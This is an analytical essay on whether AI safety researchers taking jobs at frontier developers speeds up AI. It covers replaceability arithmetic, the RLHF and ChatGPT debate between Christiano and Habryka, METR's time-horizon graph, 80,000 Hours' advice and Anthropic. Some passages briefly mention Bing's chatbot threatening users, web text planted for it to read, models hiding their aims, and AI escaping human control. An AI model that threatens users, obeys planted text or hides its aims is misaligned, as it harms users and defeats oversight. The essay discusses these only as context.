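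In the third step, if two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model until these chances fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

The dispute over replaceability is mostly about how good a chatbot a company could have built with the first step alone or another simple method.

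### From a 2015 proposal to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with computer-generated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. The first project was surprisingly successful.

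A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had also joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018 to apply RLHF to language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to deploy it in them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and the company released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

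Christiano had wanted RLHF to be a first step towards harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In his January 2023 defence, he argued that it had done little to speed up AI. He wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well and that RLHF was not yet very important to the companies' revenue. He also argued that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

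In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Three days would be about 90 times the 47 minutes attributed to the average researcher in the earlier example. He wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant.

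### The $10 billion dispute

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

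Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, reached the public directly and came out before people had noticed how good language models had become. He argued that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

He also objected that if every important product and decision got credit for $10 billion of AI investment, the total would far exceed the variation in that investment. A later comment corrected this, because the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes worth $10 billion each.

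Much of the disagreement was about what counts as AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large technology companies spent internally. He guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance could therefore account for $50–125 billion, and the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would be 8 to 20 per cent of that. Christiano replied that he could probably accept $10 billion if it meant an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent in total investment. Another commenter doubted Habryka's total and guessed that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 20 per cent.

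Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as likely as other AI investment to speed up AGI, because much of it would go directly towards building AGI, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He worried even more that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and that regulation would be harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI.

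OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate then implies that each of those weeks brought AGI forward by between half a day and two days. Habryka's upper figure would mean that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by slightly more than 15 weeks. His estimate makes more sense if GPT-4 would not have set off the same race, perhaps because OpenAI would have offered it mainly to software developers.

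Habryka and Christiano disagree more about RLHF itself. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so by his estimate RLHF accounted for little of the 1 to 4 weeks.

Commenters tried to settle this by comparing two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers from its models that people had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. One commenter, who used the models most days, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found conversations with 002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

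Even a clean result would have shown only part of what RLHF contributed, because 002's training already used human ratings, and some people count that training as a form of RLHF. The comparison could show what the reward model and the last step added, but not how a company would have done if nobody had thought of collecting ratings.

### Was anyone else building it?

Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused company had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He argued that if RLHF was so obviously useful, someone with no connection to AI safety should have been building it.

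Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

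DeepMind doesn't provide an independent case either. In September 2022 it announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, but one of the senior researchers on it was Irving, who had led the earlier work at OpenAI.

The lack of a team that developed RLHF independently is evidence against P2, but it is weaker than it looks. OpenAI was publishing its methods, so a rival had little reason to invent them separately. Companies also had less reason to hurry before ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. Christiano claimed that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and we can't tell from the years before then how long that would have taken.

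In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In some conversations it called itself Sydney and insulted or threatened users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought that if Branwen was right, Bing showed what companies could build with the best alternative to RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable".

Another commenter agreed that Microsoft had probably not used RLHF but blamed Bing's failures on poor training. The commenter's reason was that Bing repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though Google had not used RLHF for LaMDA either. Habryka offered to bet that Bing would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with imitation alone. Branwen added that Bing could search the web, which let users plant text for it to find, and that scores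 on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model handles deliberate abuse.

Bing is one product, and the account of its training was a guess. Still, the example gives some support to another commenter's view that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. Preventing bad answers matters commercially because a company may cancel a product over its worst answers. But Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot available after limiting the length of conversations, so a company could still sell a chatbot that had behaved badly.

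### RLHF after ChatGPT

RLHF soon became a standard part of training chatbots. Meta used it for the Llama 2 chat models, which it released in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT. By then researchers at Stanford had published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Anthropic and others replaced many of the human ratings with AI ratings. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and much of the ability of reasoning models comes from this training.

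Christiano was therefore right that other companies could build RLHF quickly once they wanted it, and that people would find simpler alternatives. But Meta could learn from OpenAI's papers and ChatGPT's success, and direct preference optimisation started from the mathematics of RLHF. We can only guess how long either would have taken without OpenAI's work. If others would have needed an extra year, and the field would have moved 2 per cent more slowly without RLHF during that year, then OpenAI's early work brought powerful AI forward by about a week.

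The early start also did less for safety than Christiano had hoped. He had expected the harder methods that build on RLHF to start working with fairly small language models, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. The objection he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

### Markets for ideas

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from people at the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes Christiano's defence of RLHF and rejects the assumption that others would soon have done the same work. Markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete in them, and few researchers worked at the cutting edge of AI. They also faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. A valuable idea could therefore go unused for years, even if it seemed obvious to the person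 who had it.

The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. People around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, knew about it long before most researchers did. Once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way.

Christiano disagrees with this history. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he writes that people independently discovered chain of thought several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3. He thinks the technique failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well.

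Both accounts could be true, since several people can discover an idea years before anyone makes it work in a large model. P2 depends on when others would have put the idea to use. The person who persuades a company to build a method may therefore be harder to replace than someone who only thinks of it.

Commercial pressure is much stronger now than when the post appeared. Several rich companies are looking for the same improvements, and they use AI systems to help them search. If the researcher didn't pursue a new training method that they could find in 2027, someone else would probably find it after a shorter delay than RLHF would have had in 2017. But if dangerous AI is also closer, r may be no higher than it was then.

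The post adds that capabilities research brings money and prestige, so people will find it easier to justify than caution. It therefore argues that no one should advance capabilities for the sake of safety without an overwhelming case. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that this did not match his experience. He said that many safety researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger, and that their friends and colleagues would think less of them for doing capabilities work.

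### Do early gains compound?

Second, Conjecture argues that making a discovery even slightly earlier can have large effects, because progress builds on itself. A graph in the post shows two exponential curves, and the one that starts a little higher reaches lethal AI much sooner. Conjecture also warns that many small accelerations add up.

Shah objected that the "small" gain in the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He also argued that compounding makes no difference under exponential growth. Let C be the level of capability, and suppose it grows in proportion to itself:

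dC/dt = kC.

If a discovery instantly raises C by 10 per cent, the field reaches every later level sooner by

ln(1.1)/k.

If C doubles every year, k is ln 2 and the discovery saves about seven weeks. Ten years later, C and the absolute gap between the two curves are both about 1,000 times as large, but the field is still only about seven weeks ahead.

Conjecture replied with an example about money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20 per cent a year, investment is more than $12 billion higher ten years later. That is correct, but it measures the gap in dollars rather than time. If total investment would otherwise have been $50 billion and growing at the same rate, the extra $2 billion puts it about 11 weeks ahead of schedule, and it is still about 11 weeks ahead ten years later.

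One commenter suggested that compounding might matter if growth were hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. But Shah's conclusion holds for any growth in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. A field that jumps ahead still goes through the same stages, and it reaches each one earlier by the same amount of time.

The lead can change if something else also affects the speed:

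- **The discovery raises the growth rate.** If dangerous AI is ten years away, a permanent 1 per cent increase in the growth rate saves about 36 days. Five years before dangerous AI, the same discovery would save only 18. But if others would have made it six months later, being first saves less than two days in either case.
- **The discovery starts something that lasts.** If ChatGPT led companies to build chip factories or begin a race that would not otherwise have happened, the effects could continue after others had caught up with its technology.
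- **Growth changes for outside reasons.** If C doubles only every two years by the time dangerous AI arrives, a 10 per cent lead is worth 14 weeks instead of seven. If C doubles every six months by then, it is worth less than four.

Habryka's high estimate for ChatGPT depends mainly on the view that it started a lasting race. A method that makes the next model follow instructions better is less likely to have such a lasting effect now, because the race is already under way.

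### Time lost now and time gained later

Christiano thinks early gains in AI progress usually shrink over time. Progress also depends on chips, trained people and investment, which take time to build up whatever researchers discover. If researchers leave an easy improvement unused, others can make it quickly when more money arrives. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang.

He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later AI forward by only half a year. For work on language model agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, he guessed that each day of acceleration now would slow later progress by half a day, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days. This offset can't apply to all kinds of progress at once, because if they all happened a day earlier, AI would arrive a full day earlier.

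He also considers time close to dangerous AI more valuable, because safety researchers can then study the systems that pose the danger and governments take the risk more seriously. If a later day is worth two days now and a fraction c of each lost day comes back, the net effect of losing a day now is

2c − 1

days at today's value. With c at 0.5, the loss and the gain cancel out. With c at zero, the world loses the whole day, and with c at 0.9 it gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a day.

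There is a little evidence against a large c. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described preliminary work on whether a large advance in a technology affects the speed of later progress. Such advances seemed to have no effect, whereas Christiano's argument implies that progress would slow after them. But the data set was small, and the group had not done rigorous statistics.

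Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts, for a different reason, that later days can make up for earlier ones. Some safety research has to happen in sequence, because researchers must develop one set of ideas before anyone can see what is wrong with it and find a better one. In his illustration, this takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away. Bringing AGI forward by two years would then be fatal, even if the same work also completed 900 researcher-years of safety research that could be done in parallel.

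If Soares is right, a day near the end is worth no more than a day now for sequential safety research. With c at 0.5, each day of acceleration loses half a day of research time, and hiring more safety researchers later can't make up for it. Christiano disagrees that safety research is mainly sequential and says Soares gives no real evidence for it. How sequential the work is probably depends on the type of research. Testing how models behave is easy to divide among many people, while developing a new theory of how they work may not be.

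### Whether METR's graph speeds up AI

Since 2025 there has been a similar argument about METR's best-known result, a graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

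Christiano had defended publishing such evaluations in 2023, when METR was called ARC Evals. He expected a better understanding of AI's abilities to help governments and companies take precautions, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He argued that people who build language models already know roughly what the models can do, so evaluations mostly inform outsiders.

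But investors are outsiders too. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who made one of METR's test tasks, quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia's recommendation to bet on the trend in METR's graph. An OpenAI employee had called the graph a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Moore himself called the law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. The essay concludes that the graph probably increases the danger from AI, though it accepts that governments also learn from the graph.

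A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring is not enough anymore* replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it could not have affected the many earlier models on it. The later trend shows no obvious effect either. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a researcher at METR, says time horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and that this pace seemed to continue after publication. But investment takes time to produce better models, and nobody could see an acceleration of a week or two in data like these.

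A METR employee, speaking personally, argued that AI companies already believed in self-improving AI and were trying to build it, while the public did not believe in it. The employee said that if the main effect of METR's graph were to speed up that work, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better at long tasks, and they were not. This is good evidence that the graph has not given researchers many new ideas, but it doesn't address the money that the graph may have attracted.

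Rein had expected AI progress to depend on arbitrary decisions by individual companies, but the steadiness of the trend made him think it might be more systematic than it looks from close up. That would favour P2, since a trend driven by competition and investment should continue despite the loss of most individual discoveries. But *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's statistical method produces a steady trend almost automatically. Many irregular contributions can also add up to a smooth curve, even if some of them would have taken others years to make.

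If money does drive the trend, attracting investment could matter more than making a discovery. METR's effect then depends on how much sooner investors acted because of the graph. Investors could also see the companies' growing revenue and results on other tests, so many would probably have reached similar conclusions within months. Governments could see much of the same evidence, so METR's defenders can't assume that officials would have stayed uninformed without the graph.

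## Whether the good done inside is replaceable too

METR's defenders have to discount the benefits of its graph as well as the harm, and a safety researcher considering a job at a frontier developer has to do the same for her own work. If others would have caused most of the acceleration without her, they might have done most of the safety work too. According to P3, however, others would replace less of the good she does inside than of the acceleration she causes.

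### Two replaced shares

Let S be the safety benefit of everything she does in the job, and H the harm from the acceleration, both in the same units. Let r_s be the share of the benefit that others would have produced without her, and r_c the share of the acceleration. The difference she makes by taking the job is

(1 − r_s)S − (1 − r_c)H.

If both shares equal r, this becomes (1 − r)(S − H). Raising r brings the total closer to zero but never changes its sign, so a job that does more harm than good stays harmful on balance even if many other people would take it. With S at 6 and H at 10, the total is −4 before any discount, −2 if r is 0.5 and −0.4 if r is 0.9.

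Only a difference between the two shares can turn the harm into a benefit. If r_c is 0.9 and r_s is 0.2, the total is

0.8 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = +3.8.

With the shares the other way round, it is

0.1 × 6 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.4,

which is worse than if she had ignored replacement altogether.

In general, the job does more good than harm if (1 − r_s)/(1 − r_c) is greater than H/S, which is 1.67 here. That requires r_s to be below 0.83 when r_c is 0.9, and below 0.17 when r_c is 0.5. The more replaceable the acceleration is, the smaller the difference she needs between r_c and r_s, so someone with good evidence for P1 and P2 needs only a fairly weak version of P3.

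Discounting both sides by the same share can still change whether the job is better than work elsewhere. Suppose that S is 10 and H is 6, and that she could do 2 units of good at a government institute. Before any discount, the company job is better, with a net good of 4 units. If r is 0.9 on both sides, the net good falls to 0.4 units, and the institute is better.

They also matter if the job has some other benefit. At −0.4, the job would be worth taking for skills that later let her do 1 unit of good, but at −4 it would not. 80,000 Hours thinks frontier developers are among the best places to gain skills and connections in AI, but it is wary of people doing harmful work for that reason, because the same reasoning can justify unethical actions.

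### Safety work the company would do anyway

Every frontier developer wants its models to follow instructions, so the researcher's main project has a high r_s as well as a high r_c. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* applies this reasoning to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It was a reply to people who thought research on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) made little difference because aligned AI could do it later.

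The post answers that AI systems could also do much of the alignment research. It reports that many alignment researchers seem to think aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to get useful capabilities. For tasks people can't evaluate, OpenAI's alignment team mainly planned to have AI systems do the research. If all this works, r_s is high for a lot of safety research.

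It also gives reasons for people to do some alignment research themselves. They need practice to recognise good research and to provide examples for training AI systems to do it. By trying, they also learn how hard the problem is, which could persuade decision-makers not to deploy some kinds of AI. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, mistakes in the initial human input could spread through all of them. A researcher who works on these things is harder to replace than one who fixes faults that customers complain about.

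Her job could include both kinds of work. Suppose that 4 of her 6 units of benefit come from the project on following instructions, which also causes all 10 units of harm. The other 2 come from testing whether the model hides its aims, and r_s for these tests is 0.2. For the project, r is the same on both sides, because the good and the harm come from one result. The total is then

4(1 − r) + 0.8 × 2 − 10(1 − r) = 1.6 − 6(1 − r).

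The job does 1 unit of good if r is 0.9 and 0.2 units of harm if r is 0.7. The break-even point, about 0.73, is within the range of 0.5 to 0.9 estimated earlier for safety researchers, so she can't tell from the evidence about hiring whether she should take the job. She would do better to find out how much of her time the company would let her spend on the tests, because without them the project does harm at any r below 1.

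### Who would have the post instead

The replacement for someone on a safety team would probably care about safety too, although people who rely on P3 often imagine one who doesn't. Chughtai would much rather have AI companies staffed by people who care about making AI go well than by people chasing status. But he thinks a whole generation of people who care is ending up at the frontier developers, so the runner-up for a job may well be one of them.

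There may be fewer suitable applicants than there seem to be. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, says that applicants often have great credentials but don't quite fit the roles, which can require particular skills and a lot of background knowledge about AI safety. This suggests a lower r_s. He adds that an organisation may have too few managers to take on more people even when the field needs them, and in that case a newcomer mostly takes someone else's place.

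People who care about safety can also disagree about which dangers matter most. Carlsmith expected to be substantially more worried than the typical person at Anthropic about AI systems escaping human control, and to emphasize that danger more relative to others, such as authoritarian governments using AI.

Such disagreements can push r_s in either direction. Suppose the researcher's work in the post is worth 6 units to her. The runner-up would do the same work nine-tenths as well, worth 5.4, but if she takes the post, the runner-up will do research at a university instead. Ignoring anyone further down the chain, there are three cases:

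- **They share priorities.** The university research is worth 4 units to her, so she adds 6 − 5.4 + 4 = 4.6, and r_s is 0.23.
- **They have different priorities, and the company decides what the person in the post works on.** She values the university research at only a tenth as much, or 0.4. She adds 6 − 5.4 + 0.4 = 1, and r_s is 0.83.
- **They have different priorities, and the person in the post decides.** The runner-up would have used the post for work that she values at 0.54. She adds 6 − 0.54 + 0.4 = 5.86, and r_s is 0.02.

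Unusual priorities therefore make a researcher hard to replace only if she can act on them. According to Chughtai, anyone who isn't quite senior should expect most of their impact to come from speeding up an existing research agenda, so the company usually decides what a new hire works on.

Further down the chain, displaced people are likely to share fewer of her priorities. If only a tenth of the field agrees with her about what matters most, she may value safety work at the end of a long chain at about a tenth of its usual worth. But she must count the acceleration in full, because an engineer who joins a rival speeds up AI whatever their priorities. A long chain that ends in an empty AI post can therefore lower r_c a lot while hardly lowering r_s, which counts against P3.

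The case for P3 is stronger if the company would have used the post for something else. Suppose it would otherwise have hired a product engineer who caused 12 units of acceleration harm and did no safety work. Leaving aside what that engineer does instead, r_s is zero and r_c is 1.2, so she slows AI down by taking the post. But the company could also move her to other work after she joins. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks try out for different roles.

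### Safety-minded people in capabilities jobs

If r_s is low mainly because the replacement wouldn't care about safety, the best place for a safety-minded person might be a capabilities team, where the runner-up is much more likely to be indifferent. Some people argue this, adding that capabilities staff see developments the safety team may not hear about, and that managers find it harder to dismiss concerns from an engineer than from someone whose job is to raise them.

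But S may be very small. Suppose a safety-minded engineer on a capabilities team does 1 unit of good by influencing colleagues, none of which the runner-up would have done, and 20 units of harm by speeding up AI. The total is 1 − 20(1 − r_c), which is positive only if r_c is above 0.95. The highest earlier estimate of r_c for engineers was 0.8, which would require the influence to do more than 4 units of good.

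There is some evidence that staff can influence a frontier developer. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave and he returned as chief executive. But they used that influence to restore the company's leadership, and many safety-focused staff, some of them very senior, left in spring 2024 after losing confidence in that leadership. 80,000 Hours advises people to treat influence over a company's culture as a possible bonus and to take the job mainly for some other reason.

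A company can also influence its safety researchers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), a podcast interview, Todd warns that people become more similar to those they work with. He thinks most people can't keep working for a company whose mission they reject and tend to leave within a couple of years. Still, the prospect of nobody at the top companies worrying about safety scares him, and he thinks the rare person who could cope with such a job should consider it.

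### How much the next safety hire adds

Critics of working at frontier developers often doubt that one more researcher adds much, even on a safety team. She could warn the public if the company did something dangerous, but her warning would probably be highly replaceable. Companies are likely to restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, who would know more than a newcomer and know it sooner, and some people already inside say privately that they would speak out. She would also be reluctant to speak too early, because the company could then keep her away from sensitive work.

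Her research depends on the resources the company gives her. OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly did not get it, several senior members resigned in 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. If a company holds back computing power from safety research, a new safety researcher may mostly use what other safety researchers would have used, in which case S is smaller than her output suggests.

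Returns also diminish as a team grows. The Cognitive Revolution interview discusses an argument that even ten safety-minded people inside a careless company could do a lot of good. Todd explains that this is partly because they could take the easiest opportunities first. If a team's total benefit grew with the logarithm of its size, the 11th person would add almost ten times as much as the 101st. This favours joining companies with few safety-minded people, although it may also be hardest to get anything done there.

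Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the field's talent, some of which would do more good if spread more widely. He joined anyway because he thought he could do his particular work, helping to design the character of Anthropic's models, notably better there than elsewhere. He also saw some benefit in having many colleagues with a similar focus. A researcher with a less specific reason for choosing Anthropic should give the concern more weight.

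The value of her research also depends on what people outside the company are likely to achieve. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of learning to make superintelligence safe, and researchers outside have an independent 80 per cent chance. If either success would be enough, the chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.8) = 84 per cent.

If the company has a 20% chance of success and outsiders independently have an 80% chance, a researcher who raises the company's chance by 0.01 percentage points raises the overall chance by only 0.002 points, because the outsiders would usually have succeeded anyway. Her work also speeds up AI, and if the lost time lowers the outsiders' chance by 0.0025 points, the whole benefit is cancelled. If the two starting chances were swapped, the outsiders' chance would have to fall by 0.04 points, 16 times as much, to cancel the benefit.

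People who disagree about working at AI companies may therefore agree about how much one researcher can achieve. Todd thinks much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely catastrophe is. People who think alignment research will almost certainly fail tend to see an indefinite pause as the only option, so they put S close to zero. People who expect AI development to continue, and think humanity will probably survive it, are much keener to improve the odds from inside the companies.

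### Lent credibility

Some effects of taking a job depend on who takes it. If a well-known safety researcher joins a frontier developer, people may think the company is safer than it is. Carlsmith warned that his own move to Anthropic could signal more endorsement than he intended and lead people to trust the company too much.

A company can also use safety research for publicity, but a paper by the runner-up might serve that purpose nearly as well. However, the runner-up can't lend the company a better-known researcher's reputation. Let L be the harm from the unjustified trust a researcher creates, and r_L the share of that harm that would occur anyway. The job's total value then falls by (1 − r_L)L. If L is 2 and r_L is 0.1, it falls by 1.8, which turns the mixed job's gain of 1 into a loss of 0.8. L is close to zero for someone unknown outside their university.

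This makes P3 harder to apply to the people it seems to fit best. A famous researcher may have a low r_s because few others have the same ideas or the same access to a company's leaders. But their reputation is just as hard to replace, so anyone who counts their special influence in full should do the same for the unearned trust.

The credibility people gain from working at an AI company can help safety too. Chughtai notes that a wide range of people respect the opinions of former employees, and that an OpenAI whistleblower testified to a committee of the US Senate. But former employees have to be free to speak, and until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

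Carlsmith tried to limit the misleading signal by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started. Anthropic also agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. These steps probably reduce L among people who follow the debate closely, but they have less effect on anyone who only hears that another prominent person worried about AI risk has joined the company.

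### 80,000 Hours' advice and its job board

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at frontier AI developers are among the best for reducing catastrophic risks. These include alignment research, certain governance work, and information security to prevent model theft. It recommends avoiding most other jobs there, from making models more powerful to marketing and fundraising, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company to be a force for good. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that has accelerating AI as a primary effect, although it allows exceptions.

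This advice doesn't depend on P3. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up AI, which means S is greater than H. A job doing such research does good whenever r_s and r_c are equal. A high r_s is then a reason to look for a better job elsewhere, but the job is harmful only if r_s is far enough above r_c.

The charity has a stricter rule for its job board. It doesn't list a job it considers harmful on balance, even if a reader might do less harm than the person who would otherwise be hired. Suppose a reader would do 7 units of net harm in a job and the runner-up would do 10. The reader would prevent 3 units of harm by taking the job, much like Bernard Williams's George, who could keep someone more zealous out of a weapons laboratory by working there himself. The charity still wouldn't list the job, because it considers taking such a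 job too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. It also wouldn't list a job that someone could make beneficial only by doing it badly.

The job board might list a job in which the average recruit would do harm but a reader of the board would do good, though the board's manager could not immediately think of an example. In that case, the reader's work has to be good in itself, not just less harmful than someone else's.

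Critics think 80,000 Hours still trusts such judgements too much. In *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (2024), the forum user Raemon argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and that two waves of departing alignment staff showed that insiders could do little to improve it. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there, but only with unusual skill and a plan for resisting the company's culture. A commenter objected that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, with people who cared less about safety. One reply was that replaceability would make a typical recruit's effect close to neutral, but still slightly harmful, because OpenAI hires competent people and is good at directing them into capabilities work.

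By then the charity had restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Another critic questioned whether the remaining safety listings would improve anyone's plans, since anyone qualified for those jobs would already know about them. If that is right, the extra applicants the board attracts mostly know less about the company and the field, and they are the least likely to do safety work there that the runner-up for the job could not do.

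## Whether a company is replaceable: "if we do not build it, others will"

A safety researcher could be right that a frontier developer would easily fill her post and still be helping a company that makes AI more dangerous. People who found, fund or publicly endorse a frontier developer directly face the question of whether the company makes AI more dangerous. Many of them answer by applying P1 to the whole company, arguing that if it didn't build powerful AI, others would build it about as soon.

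Whether others would build it depends on what would happen to the company's people and chips. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, rivals would probably hire most of its staff and rent the computers it uses. One participant in an online debate about AI companies expected their thousands of highly paid employees to regroup in some other form. If nobody had founded Anthropic, many of its first researchers would probably have stayed at OpenAI. Most of the labour would still have gone into AI, but there would have been one fewer strong competitor. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is over how much that matters.

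### The field with and without Anthropic

Carlsmith felt worse about the AI field when he imagined it without Anthropic. His main reason was that a frontier developer is unusually well placed to study the most capable models and publish the results, show officials alarming behaviour in its own systems, support regulation and set an example for the industry. He thinks these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also distrusts any argument that relies on the company doing such things at a crippling commercial cost.

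Carlsmith's caution about what the staff would otherwise be doing could change the answer. Suppose Anthropic's safety work does 10 units of good and its capabilities work does 8 units of harm, for an apparent net benefit of 2 units. If its safety staff would have done 6 units of good elsewhere, and its engineers 3 units of harm at rivals, the company adds only 4 units of good and 5 of harm, a net harm of 1 unit. Carlsmith lists the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic among the reasons why imagining the field without the company might mislead.

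He relies on the prospect that someone else will build superintelligence because he does not think that better medicine or faster economic growth justifies the present risk of building it. He accepts that people also misuse this justification, for instance when they mostly want to be involved. He supports an agreement among governments and companies that nobody will build superintelligence until they understand the technology much better, which would address the problem of others going ahead.

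Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a more specific version of the argument. He writes that his company not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. This is a claim about who would build it rather than when. It could be true even if Anthropic's absence delayed AI by years, so it doesn't show that acceleration is small.

One commenter thought Carlsmith's post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and argued that he had ignored the option of working against harmful companies, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking a treaty to restrain all of them. Another replied that Carlsmith had judged the objections and the answers to them differently. The point about a treaty is a good one, because it accepts that others would build superintelligence and proposes restraining them. Carlsmith answers that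 people inside companies can also promote restraint, by testing for dangers and sharing what they find, and that a pause is most useful if somebody has worked out how to make AI safe by the end of it.

He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked whether investors would then replace Amodei with someone who would pursue profit. According to a note in the same discussion, a trust meant to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors could not dismiss him on their own. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust first. If so, investors could replace a chief executive who tried to stop, which makes a promise to stop less reliable.

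### A good job in a harmful company

Carlsmith would not refuse a job at Anthropic merely because he concluded that the company did more harm than good. He accepts that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing. But some jobs have a different effect from that of the company as a whole.

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff does 100 units of good and 150 of harm. A new employee who increases everything it does by 0.1 per cent adds 0.1 units of good and 0.15 of harm. If she mostly does safety research, she might instead add 0.3 units of good and the same 0.15 of harm. Her work then does good overall, even though the company does not. Carlsmith thinks some safety researchers he knows are in this position, including some at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

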